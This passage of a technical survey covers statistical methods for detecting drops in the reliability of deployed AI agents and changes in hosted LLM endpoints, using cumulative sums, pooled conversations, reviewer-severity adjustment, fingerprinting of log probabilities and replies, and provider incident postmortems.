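This was partly because of the monitor's design, which couldn't give an alarm before turn 40. Şenol later tried a cumulative sum on single turns, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. On artificial streams with a shift of 0.3 at turn 31, it gave an alarm by turn 33 in 45% of cases, while the frozen monitor gave none. On the real conversations, it caught 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini, with no false alarms in 12 stationary conversations. Şenol had set the thresholds on that model. With the same thresholds, it caught 14 of 18 changes for Llama but gave false alarms in 3 of 12 stationary conversations.

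### Pooling six conversations

Combining conversations helped more than changing the chart. When Şenol averaged accuracy over six conversations at the same turn, a cumulative sum detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. In simulations, the smallest drop in accuracy that the monitors detected 80% of the time shrank from about 0.5 with one conversation to 0.2 with six and 0.1 with 18. The scheduled changes in the real data lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so monitoring a single conversation was unlikely to reveal them.

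The false-alarm rate of the pooled monitor is almost unknown. Each model had only 12 stationary conversations, which make two groups of six. One of Gemma's two groups gave a false alarm and neither of Llama's did. If $n$ null streams produce no alarm at all, the 95% upper bound on the true chance of a false alarm per stream is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 78% for two streams and 22% for twelve. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes 59 streams without a single alarm. For an operator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm per month, that would be nearly five years of healthy months, so in practice the check has to use simulated or resampled data.

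In one other test, Şenol had plenty of null data, but detection was no better. He replayed sessions from the first study in random order, switching partway through from conversations without the model's earlier answers to conversations with them. He used 2,000 shuffled null streams to set the thresholds and another 2,000 to check them. The best configuration detected the switch in 6.7% of runs, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%.

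All the models are old, and none was a leading model even when tested. Şenol tried a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions were too easy for it. The speed of the collapse may therefore be a poor guide to how current agents behave. The need to pool conversations applies to any model, because it follows from the arithmetic of small samples.

### Disagreement as a substitute for grades

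Stability and consistency are attractive measures because they require only a few extra model calls. Mousist (2026), in *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, tested a similar idea on a model that estimates how much of a thermal satellite image shows surface types such as water, cloud and ice. The monitor prompted the model for the same description in six wordings, measured how much the answers disagreed, and kept a cumulative sum for each of six surface types. Mousist used 2,000 simulated sequences of clean images to set the threshold so that the six charts together would give a false alarm in 5% of the sequences. He then degraded the images in five steps.

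When Mousist added stripes to the images, three charts raised alarms. The ice-and-snow chart was the first, at the second step, and the model's error on ice and snow eventually rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points. Disagreement can reveal this kind of failure. But the error on clouds rose from 12.8 to 15.0 points with no alarm. When he blurred the images instead, the ice-and-snow chart raised an alarm although the error had fallen slightly. The 135 test images overlapped and came from 15 scenes, so they provided less independent evidence than 135 separate images would.

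Together with Şenol's results, this is a good reason to keep grading a sample of sessions for correctness. The operator can use an alarm based on disagreement to choose which sessions to grade first.

### Agents that learn while the chart is running

Some agents are supposed to change their answers over time, so unchanging answers can be a sign of failure. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered 50 questions from their own memories and learned by questioning one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions kept changing. Agents that never replaced an old memory soon fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than chance, while agents that updated their memories did far better.

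Helm and colleagues condensed all the agents' answers at each step into a single number and drew Shewhart limits around it. When they fixed the limits using steps 100 to 300, the number fell below the lower limit and the chart gave repeated false alarms. The number stayed mostly within the limits when they recalculated them from the latest 200 steps. They conclude that a system that learns from its surroundings needs limits recalculated from recent data, but they also found that such limits can miss a sufficiently slow deterioration.

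The chart used by Helm and colleagues tracks how the answers change, not whether they are right. An agent that learns well should have a steady or falling failure rate, so a chart of graded failures can keep a fixed baseline even when a chart of behaviour cannot. The experiment also makes the method look slightly better than it would in live use, because the number for each step was calculated from the entire run, including later steps that a live monitor would not yet have seen.

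### Simulated drift in medical AI

Medical researchers have run more experiments of this kind than agent researchers have, and they usually report both detection delay and false alarms. One of the clearest appears in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, a 2024 paper from a team led by the US Food and Drug Administration. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues generated a daily performance score with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.05, lowered the mean to 0.83 on a known day, and repeated this 1,000 times for various settings of a two-sided cumulative sum.

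The usual advice is to set the allowance, which the chart subtracts from each day's deviation, to half the shift one wants to detect. The shift here was 0.6 standard deviations, so the allowance should have been 0.3, but the experiment used 0.6 and 1.0. The last column below gives the approximate delay with an allowance of 0.3 and the threshold adjusted to keep the same interval between false alarms.

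| Allowance | Threshold | Mean days between false alarms | Mean delay in days | Delay with allowance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 404 | 26.5 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1,251 | 37 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8,197 | 184 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 62,519 | 424 | 50 |

With an allowance of 1.0, the total tends to fall even after the change, so an alarm comes only through a chance run of bad days. Most of the delay in the bottom row comes from this setting, which is meant for a much larger loss, so the row isn't typical of how cumulative sums perform on small losses.

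A second simulation replaced the artificial score with the performance of a small neural network, with the same average drop and the same standard deviation. The delays hardly changed, so the normal approximation was good enough to predict them. But with an allowance of 1.0 and a threshold of 4, false alarms came every 1,038 days instead of every 8,197, about eight times as often as the approximation predicted. A likely reason is that the network's score could not exceed 1, which leaves a longer tail on the low side.

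The third experiment used real mammograms. A prize-winning cancer-detection model read 100 cancer-free examinations a day for 60 days, after which the experimenters put every image through a noise filter. Depending on the settings, the chart detected the change in three to nine days on average, and false alarms were at least 285 days apart. For one setting, the estimate of one false alarm every 15,000 days rests on only about four false alarms in the whole experiment, because each run had just 60 days before the change. The filter improved the one measure the chart tracked, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly cleared, from 83.7% to 87.6%. Because the images contained no cancers, the experiment could not show whether the filter made the model miss more of them.

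A later study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (2026), monitored the share of examinations that the model called negative, a measure that needs no labels. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations took five days to detect on average, with 293 days between false alarms. For the customer-service agent with 200 graded sessions a day, a shift of that size would raise the failure rate from 10% to about 13.2%, a change well above the two-point loss.

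*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) compared a cumulative sum with a three-sigma chart on simulated CT scans from a clinic. Images of an unfamiliar kind made up at most 1% of each day's scans in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. The cumulative sum signaled two days after the change. The three-sigma chart signaled on day 37 but did not signal again, so a radiologist could easily have dismissed the alarm as a fluke.

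### Thresholds that don't transfer

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated risk models for 16 diseases, each in three randomly generated patient populations. A cumulative sum tracked the gap in error rates between two groups of patients, using 1,200 patients at a time. After 20 such windows they introduced a change. The threshold was a multiple of the noise in each run's own healthy period, and they tried three multiples:

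| Threshold | Changes detected, of 48 | Mean delay in windows | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 | 59 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 |

The errors were concentrated in particular populations, although the averages look like the familiar trade-off between delay and false alarms. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The population with the most missed changes had the noisiest healthy period, so the rule gave it the highest threshold, although its change was the hardest to see. An operator who tunes a monitor on one customer's sessions and installs it for another could therefore get false alarms or miss real changes.

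With only three populations, the experiment can't show how common such mismatches are. The 27 false alarms were also clustered in just five runs. Roy and colleagues count every one and report an average of 21 windows between false alarms. Counting only the first alarm in each run raises the average to more than 100 windows.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result when they benchmarked 14 drift detectors in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They introduced changes into seven real datasets, for instance by swapping class labels, then tuned each detector on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh. Settings chosen this way worked significantly better than the software defaults. STEPD, the simplest of the three detectors that did best, tests whether accuracy in a recent window differs from accuracy before it, much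 like the comparison of two windows described earlier. The overall score combines false alarms with missed changes, so a detector can score well on a new dataset even if its false-alarm rate differs from the rate on the datasets used for tuning.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

A detector that gives constant alarms will seem fast, so *What Changed?* (2026) tested standard detectors twice, first with default settings and then after tuning each one to give no false alarms on a set of null streams. With default settings, Page-Hinkley had a false-alarm rate of 0.13, missed 5% of changes and took 90 to 690 observations to detect the rest. ADWIN had a false-alarm rate of 0.18, missed 60% of the changes in a widely used artificial data stream, and took 56 to 5,320 observations to detect a change.

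Tuning the detectors to avoid false alarms made them much less useful. Page-Hinkley reached zero false alarms only at a threshold that missed every change in the same artificial stream, and ADWIN still missed 60%. DDM and a variant called EDDM gave false alarms at every setting tried. Zero is a strict target, though, and an operator who accepts one false alarm a year could choose a more sensitive setting. The paper also presents its own rival monitor. For an agent's operator, the paper's most useful finding is that the tuned detectors still raised alarms when only the mix of inputs had changed, as happens when the shop's foreign customers start asking about customs.

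*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared how quickly detectors notice that a language model has started making things up, with each detector set to average one false alarm per 100 tokens. Replacing a simple score for each token with a better one shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens. Accumulating that score in a cumulative sum shortened it by another 4.5 tokens, about a third as much. Letting the score take account of the preceding text cut a further 1.9 tokens, which could be due to chance. The cumulative sum would probably matter relatively more for detecting a two-point loss in reliability, because its advantage is greatest when each observation carries very little information.

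Detecting a change also doesn't identify its cause. Li's experiment, which compared several tests on real changes of grader, included a way to check whether the grader was responsible. One monitor followed the scores of new sessions, and a second followed the grader's scores on a fixed set of answers that people had already labelled. As with regrading old sessions, an alarm from the second monitor suggests that the grader changed. The rule was to attribute the change to the grader if the second monitor's alarm came before the first monitor's or within 300 items after it.

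When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the main monitor responded as it would if the agent had become worse. The rule correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 240 on the second, where the instructions lowered scores more. After a silent change of model version, it never identified the agent as the cause. The drawback is that the operator may have to wait for up to 300 items before attributing a change to the agent, which would take a day and a half for the example agent.

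### From injected changes to production

An experimenter who injects a change controls its size and timing, and usually makes it sudden and permanent. The experimenter can use this test to find software errors, compare detectors fairly, and show that a monitor is too insensitive to detect a given loss of reliability. The test doesn't show that the monitor will perform as well on live data, where the noise is often worse.

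Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle each dataset before they introduce a change. This is necessary because the original order may contain unknown changes that would distort the count of false alarms. But shuffling also removes weekly cycles, correlated failures and outages that last several days. These are major sources of false alarms in production, so a false-alarm rate from shuffled data is likely to be too low.

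An operator can avoid part of this problem by injecting a change into old grades without shuffling them. For the example agent, turning a random one in 45 successes into a failure from some date onwards raises the failure rate from 10% to 12% and leaves the weekly pattern and the correlations between sessions almost intact. The operator can repeat this for many starting dates and measure the detection delay each time. Random failures are spread more evenly than real ones, since a broken tool causes every session that depends on it to fail and doesn't affect the others, so the test is worth repeating with all the extra failures in one kind of task.

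A monitor often cannot be judged without an injected change. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on stored scans from British hospitals. They monitored how often each program reported each finding, and set every control limit so that about 5% of 5,000 simulated healthy records would cross it. The charts gave a few signals. The vendors had not updated their programs during the study, so the signals could reflect a change in the patients or images, or they could have arisen by chance.

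An operator also can't learn from injected changes how often real ones occur, and the value of an alarm depends on that. Suppose a monitor gives one false alarm a year and detects every real drop in reliability. If the agent gets worse four times a year, four in five alarms are real, but if it gets worse once every four years, only one in five is, even though the monitor performs identically in every experiment.

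## Deployed systems observed over months

Only months of observation can show how often a deployed agent's reliability changes, and few people have published such data. The most detailed study covers one firm's agent and includes graded sessions and a record of releases. Other researchers have tracked hosted models from outside by sending them the same prompts every few hours or every day.

### An interviewing agent and its reviewers

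Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a voice-and-video agent that conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 job interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. Between 26 March and 24 August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. Their form had nine groups of checks, such as latency, conversation structure and whether audio and video stayed in sync. The main measure averages the share of checks passed in each group, expressed in standard deviations across all scored recordings. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or lost data.

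*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary working paper. It identifies Esposito as micro1's chief economist, so it is not an outside audit. But it reports its weak points in unusual detail, and its most useful finding is about the reviewers rather than the agent.

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch, while reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Within the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

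B was not consistently stricter than A. Within the same batches, B flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on latency, where reviewers must judge how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. A single correction for strictness would therefore leave errors in most of the nine groups.

B's arrival pulled down the average score while the agent was improving. From 9 May to 10 August, the index rose by 0.48 after adjustment for reviewers. By the end of that period B was scoring 112 of the 260 recordings in a batch, or 43%, which lowered the raw average by

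$$0.43 \times 0.79 \approx 0.34.$$

As a result, the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole study, the raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjustment. Anyone at the firm who read only the raw averages would have thought that the agent's performance had not changed since March.

### The two-stage estimate

The first stage separates the reviewers from the agent. Zhang and Esposito write the score that reviewer $r$ gives interview $i$ in batch $t$ as

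$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt},$$

where $\theta_t$ is the agent's level in that batch, $\gamma_r$ is the reviewer's severity and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ is everything particular to the interview. When two reviewers score the same batch, the difference between their averages estimates the difference in severity. When one reviewer scores two batches, the difference between those averages estimates the change in the agent. A regression combines all such comparisons, with reviewer A as the reference.

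This works only if reviewers receive equally difficult interviews within a batch and their severity stays constant. The second condition doesn't quite hold. In the nine batches that A and B shared, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.015). As a check, Zhang and Esposito calculated the trend from A's scores alone, which requires no adjustment, and got 0.124 a month.

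The second stage deals with sampling noise. It treats each batch estimate $\hat\theta_t$ as the sum of sampling noise $\nu_t$ and a latent level $\mu_t$, which nobody observes directly. Between one batch and the next, the latent level moves at random, up or down, with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t) = q\,\Delta_t,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the number of weeks between the batches and $q$ is the variance of one week's movement. If the noise in different batches is independent, two neighbouring estimates differ with variance

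$$q\,\Delta_t + \operatorname{Var}(\nu_t) + \operatorname{Var}(\nu_{t+1}).$$

The number of recordings determines the sampling variances, so any excess variance is evidence of movement. Sampling noise alone would give a typical difference of about 0.07 standard deviations between two full batches of about 260 recordings. At the estimated $q$, the typical difference is 0.13.

The model uses its estimate of $q$ to weight each batch against its neighbours. If it uses only current and earlier batches, a batch of 260 recordings gets about 84% of the weight, and earlier batches share the rest. The last batch would get about 42%, because incomplete data left it with only 35 recordings. With equal batches at equal intervals, this calculation is an EWMA, except that λ comes from the data instead of the operator. The published path also uses later batches to correct earlier ones, which a live monitor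 can't do.

On that path, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations (standard error 0.07) from 29 March to 10 August. Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5%. Around the release of 12 April, the index rose by 0.20 while critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points, so an operator who charted only the index would have recorded that release as a success.

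Some of those failures may not have been the agent's. Loss of synchronisation accounted for 73% of critical failures, and the recording system had a fault that could overwrite a candidate's first recording with a second when the candidate reconnected. The fault began at an unknown date, and a reviewer could easily have blamed the agent for its effects.

### Movement that the change log doesn't explain

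The firm made three production releases that could affect behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. To find out how much of the movement these releases explained, Zhang and Esposito estimated $q$ again, allowing the level to jump at each release so that only the other intervals contributed to the estimate. They then also allowed a jump between 9 May and 1 June, when the index had made its largest move.

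| Intervals that count towards the estimate | Standard deviation of one week's movement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 |
| Those without a release | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 |
| Those without a release or the late-May jump | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.151 |

Leaving out the releases hardly changed the estimate, so the index moved about as much between releases as across them. It moved in three steps, one around the April release, one in late May and one around the late-July releases, with no detectable movement otherwise. The late-May step was the largest, at 0.34 standard deviations, and came seven weeks after the previous release.

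Part of that step may come from the reviewers. In the 1 June batch, reviewer B scored only 0.53 below reviewer A, so adding the average gap of 0.79 to B's half of the scores overcorrects them and raises the batch average by about 0.13. Overcorrection also raises the previous batch's average by about 0.06. Without it, the step would be closer to 0.27 than 0.34 on reviewer A's scale, though the gaps for single batches are noisy.

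A change in how both reviewers read the form would be harder to detect, because the gap between them would stay the same and A's own trend would be affected too. Zhang and Esposito assume this didn't happen. The firm could have tested this assumption by mixing some of April's recordings into the August batches without telling the reviewers.

If the step was real, it has three possible causes, and the data can't separate them:

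- Somebody may have changed a setting, a server or a prompt that the firm keeps outside its code repository, so the change log would not show it.
- The provider may have updated a model behind its fixed version name.
- The candidates may have changed. Software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August.

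Stratifying or reweighting by type of job would be the natural way to examine the last possibility, but this was impossible because the scored recordings had no identifier for the job or the candidate. Operators can avoid this problem by storing the task type, model name and configuration with every graded session. More frequent batches would also have helped, since the scores only narrow the date of the jump to between 21 May and 1 June.

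One comparison is evidence against a general drift in scoring. On 23 April the provider launched a new model that the agent did not use, and the index changed by only 0.02 across that date.

### Two checks from outside the form

Support tickets provided a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which users filed through the same system. Relative to the estimated number of interviews, they fell by about 7% a month. Zhang and Esposito conclude only that the tickets and the reviewers agree on the direction of the trend, because many candidates who have a bad interview never complain, and the share who do may change.

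Tickets per interview rose in June and July before falling, although the index had already made its biggest jump by 1 June. The timing of tickets better matches that of critical failures, which declined gradually from May to August. This is plausible, since a candidate is more likely to complain about a dropped session than about a slightly disorganised conversation.

The pre-release version of the agent was a more worrying case. Reviewers also rated their overall impression of each recording from 1 to 10. For this version, the average rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 between two four-week periods, while the nine groups of checks barely changed and the index fell only from 0.02 to −0.11. The checklist left out whatever the reviewers disliked, so a chart of its results could not detect the problem. One reviewer did nearly all of this scoring, so a change in that person's mood or standards could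 have contributed, but a fall of more than four points deserves investigation regardless of the index.

### When an evaluation goes stale

An operator who grades sessions every day always has recent evidence. Human review of whole recordings is expensive, however, and usually comes in batches, so the operator has to decide how long to trust the last one. Suppose that the estimate of the agent's level after that batch has variance $P$, and that nobody grades anything for the next $s$ weeks. The level moves by an unknown amount with variance $q$ each week, so the uncertainty grows to

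$$P + qs.$$

Let $D$ be the size of a change that the operator would want to know about. The standard deviation of the forecast reaches $D$ when $P + qs = D^2$, or

$$s = \frac{D^2-P}{q}.$$

For the interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito set $D$ to 0.20, the change around the April release. Their forecasts imply that $P$ is about 0.003, and the movement between releases gives $q = 0.086^2 \approx 0.0074$. The horizon is then

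$$s = \frac{0.040-0.003}{0.0074} \approx 5 \text{ weeks}.$$

With the 95% interval for $q$, it runs from 1 week to 21.

Five weeks is a lenient limit, because by then the agent's true level has about a one-in-three chance of differing from the last estimate by more than 0.20. To keep that chance below 5%, an operator would need a new batch after about one week.

The calculation also assumes that the level moves a little every week, but the index moved in steps. One step between releases produced nearly all of the estimated $q$. Without that step, the estimated drift rate is zero and an evaluation would never go stale, while at the upper end of the interval it would do so in less than two weeks.

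Counting step changes may be a more natural way to describe this agent. One unexplained step in 19 weeks suggests about a 23% chance of another in the next five, if steps occur at random. A rate estimated from one event is hardly more precise than the five-week figure, but it helps the operator understand the risk better. The old evaluation will probably still be accurate, but another step could make it wrong by a lot.

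### How often to evaluate

Evaluating more often costs more but leaves less time for the agent to change unseen. Zhang and Esposito combine the two costs. Suppose a batch costs $c$ and the operator evaluates every $h$ weeks. The uncertainty rises in a straight line from $P_0$ just after a batch to $P_0 + qh$ just before the next, so it averages $P_0 + qh/2$. If each unit of variance costs κ a week in bad decisions, the average weekly cost is

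$$\frac{c}{h} + \kappa\left(P_0 + \frac{qh}{2}\right).$$

$P_0$ also depends on the interval. A new batch with sampling variance $R$ combines with the old estimate according to

$$\frac{1}{P_0} = \frac{1}{P_0+qh} + \frac{1}{R},$$

and solving for $P_0$ gives

$$P_0 = \frac{\sqrt{(qh)^2 + 4qhR}-qh}{2}.$$

When batches are large enough that $R$ is small compared with $qh$, $P_0$ is close to $R$ whatever the interval. The operator then only has to balance $c/h$ against $\kappa qh/2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c/h^2 = \kappa q/2$, and therefore

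$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}.$$

The best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of review divided by the cost of mistakes. Halving the cost of review therefore shortens the interval by only about 30%. If mistakes become four times as expensive, the interval should halve.

Zhang and Esposito did not calculate $h^*$ because they didn't know κ, but one can solve the formula for κ given an interval. Reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. Evaluating every fortnight is therefore best if an error of 0.20 standard deviations costs the firm about $9,700 a week. If the same error costs $1,000 a week, the best interval is about six weeks, or between three and thirteen given the uncertainty in $q$. These calculations exclude the engineers' time, which would lengthen the interval.

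In the formula, information has value only if somebody can act on it. If the firm can't repair the agent, or has already set its repair schedule, evaluation won't reduce failures, however often the firm does it. Reviewers in this study produced findings every two weeks, while the production system changed three times in five months. This suggests that the firm lacked repairs more than information, although a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

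Grading at regular intervals is also a poor way to catch changes that the operator knows about. It makes more sense to grade a batch after every release and use the scheduled batches to look for unannounced changes.

### Hourly queries to 189 endpoints

The provider is the only possible cause of the late-May step that outsiders can monitor. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of openly published models, concludes that a model's name isn't enough to identify what an application is using, because providers run the same model with different software, safety layers and numerical precision.

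Comparing an endpoint's benchmark scores every day is expensive. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) instead used a two-sample test to check whether answers from an endpoint and answers from a reference model come from the same distribution. The test doesn't need answer keys, but it still requires many answers.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a possible next token, and these values contain far more information than the chosen token alone. They vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, because of the same server noise that makes an agent's runs differ.

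To allow for this noise, the method compares averages. For each of $k$ tokens, let $\bar a_i$ be the average log probability in one window of 24 samples and $\bar b_i$ the average in the next. The statistic is

$$S = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|.$$

With hourly queries, this compares one day with the day before. An $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

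Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months. They reported a change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean, both calculated over 100 samples. Judging each endpoint by its own past variance is sensible because a fixed limit would constantly trigger alarms on the noisy ones.

They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from 7 providers. Adding up the time for which they watched each endpoint gives 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The providers differed widely:

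| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Years of observation | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |

OpenAI's models may still change, even though no changes were observed. If changes arrive independently, seeing none in 6.9 years is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 a year. The sample also covers only endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers.

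It is not known how many of the 37 were real changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without a list of true changes, the researchers can't calculate a false-alarm or detection rate for live endpoints.

The very wide limit of 12 standard deviations is understandable because $S$ is unlikely to be normally distributed and successive windows overlap by 23 hours. If $S$ were normal, a limit of five standard deviations would produce only about 0.1 false alarms across the study's roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons. An operator who copies the rule has to keep the newest value out of the running mean and standard deviation. Otherwise the alarm could never go off, because no value can lie more than 9.9 standard deviations from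 the mean of 100 values that include it.

Like any comparison with a trailing baseline, this one probably misses gradual changes. If a provider moves traffic to a new version evenly over two weeks, neighbouring days differ by only a fourteenth of the total change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that cumulative sums might improve detection.

### Tests that need only the reply

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. Server noise then determines which token is chosen, so the reply varies even at a temperature of zero. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the reply is then the same every time.

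Finding such prompts takes only trial and error. The search sends each candidate three times and keeps it if the replies differ, which catches a prompt with two equally likely replies 75% of the time. The search found at least one usable prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints surveyed.

The daily check asks five of these prompts three times each and compares the replies with 50 collected at the start. With only three replies, an even tie gives identical replies a quarter of the time, so there is a 76% chance that at least one of the five prompts looks as if its tie had broken. The monitor therefore measures how far each prompt's new replies are from its old ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages this distance over the five prompts. The distance averages about 0.25 if the ties are still even and rises to 0.5 or more if they all break. The researchers counted a change only if the average stayed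 below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

A study that monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log directly confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes, at different providers, may have come from a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

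Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the two rates aren't comparable because the later study chose cheap endpoints and used a different rule. Neither study gives a reliable rate for the particular endpoint an agent depends on. An operator can measure that rate directly with hourly checks, which cost about 50 cents a year.

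*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes larger samples, making 800 short requests every few hours. It uses a permutation test to compare the replies with those from a baseline sample, and accumulates the evidence in e-values, the betting-based measure of evidence used in anytime-valid tests. After an alarm, the latest sample becomes the new baseline.

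In trials on a self-hosted model, the monitor detected a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next sample. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 samples to detect. In November 2025, the monitor tracked Kimi K2 at several providers. The version hosted by its developer, Moonshot, triggered no alarms, while the version at DeepInfra triggered one at nearly every sample.

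That second result probably reflects overdispersion rather than a new model every few hours. The permutation test accounts only for the noise within the two samples it compares. If a provider spreads requests over different machines, replies can vary from hour to hour even when nobody has changed anything, and the test flags each variation as a change. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Comparing each endpoint with its own past variance, as the log-probability study did, would raise few alarms for an endpoint that is always this noisy.

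The best evidence for the monitor is a single case. In December 2025 the monitor raised an alarm on an endpoint run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### A changed model and a less reliable agent

The Parasail case also shows why an operator shouldn't treat such alarms as drift in reliability. The model was presumably the same before and after the move, and nobody reported that its answers had become worse. Outside monitors are extremely sensitive to differences. In laboratory tests, the log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, a small adjustment of the model's weights on one example. In one live case, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to a superficial change in how the endpoint converts tokens to text.

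Even large differences in individual answers can leave the failure rate alone. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on running models at lower numerical precision, separates the answers that a change hurts, from right to wrong, from those that it helps, from wrong to right. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{helps} - \text{hurts}}{N}.$$

If 40 answers in 1,000 go wrong and 40 others come right, 8% of the answers have changed correctness but accuracy is the same.

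*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) tested many ways of compressing models and found that accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point, even though many answers flipped between right and wrong. One 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on a hard benchmark and 3–6% on an easier one. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studied models converted to run on personal devices and found that inputs with a narrow margin were the ones likely to flip, but only where overall accuracy held. The outside tests deliberately use near-tied prompts, so their replies can change even when hardly any of an agent's real tasks are affected.

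An apparently trivial change can also make an agent much less reliable. A model that starts to format its answers differently may break the program that reads them. Small losses also accumulate because an agent takes many steps. If a session needs 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, 9.5% of sessions fail. If the success rate per step falls to 99.4%, 11.3% fail. That drop of 0.1 percentage points would be very hard to detect in a test of single answers, but it raises the session failure rate by 1.8 points, almost the whole two-point loss that the customer-service agent's charts are meant to detect.

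To find out which kind of change has occurred, the operator can compare results on a fixed set of tasks from before and after the alarm. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 tasks have different results, with 50 going from success to failure and 30 from failure to success, so the success rate falls by two percentage points. If the change were harmless, each of the 80 would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √80, or about 9. The observed difference of 20 is 2.2 standard deviations. The same two-point loss between two separate samples of 1,000 tasks would be only 1.5 standard deviations at a failure rate near 10%. Random differences between runs don't invalidate the test, because they are also equally likely to go either way.

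After an outside alarm, the operator can also give the ordinary chart's cumulative sum the same head start it gets after a repair, which can help the chart detect drift sooner. At about one outside alarm a year, this would add few false alarms.

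## Incident reports and operating guidance

Outside monitoring can show that a hosted model has changed, but rarely why. Three investigations published by providers give dates, causes and sometimes the share of traffic affected. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in its Claude models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also from Anthropic, covers changes to its coding agent in spring 2026. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's search for faults in its coding agent, Codex. Both companies were writing about their own mistakes and chose what to disclose.

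| Fault | Began | Fixed | Published extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude: corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | a small share of users |
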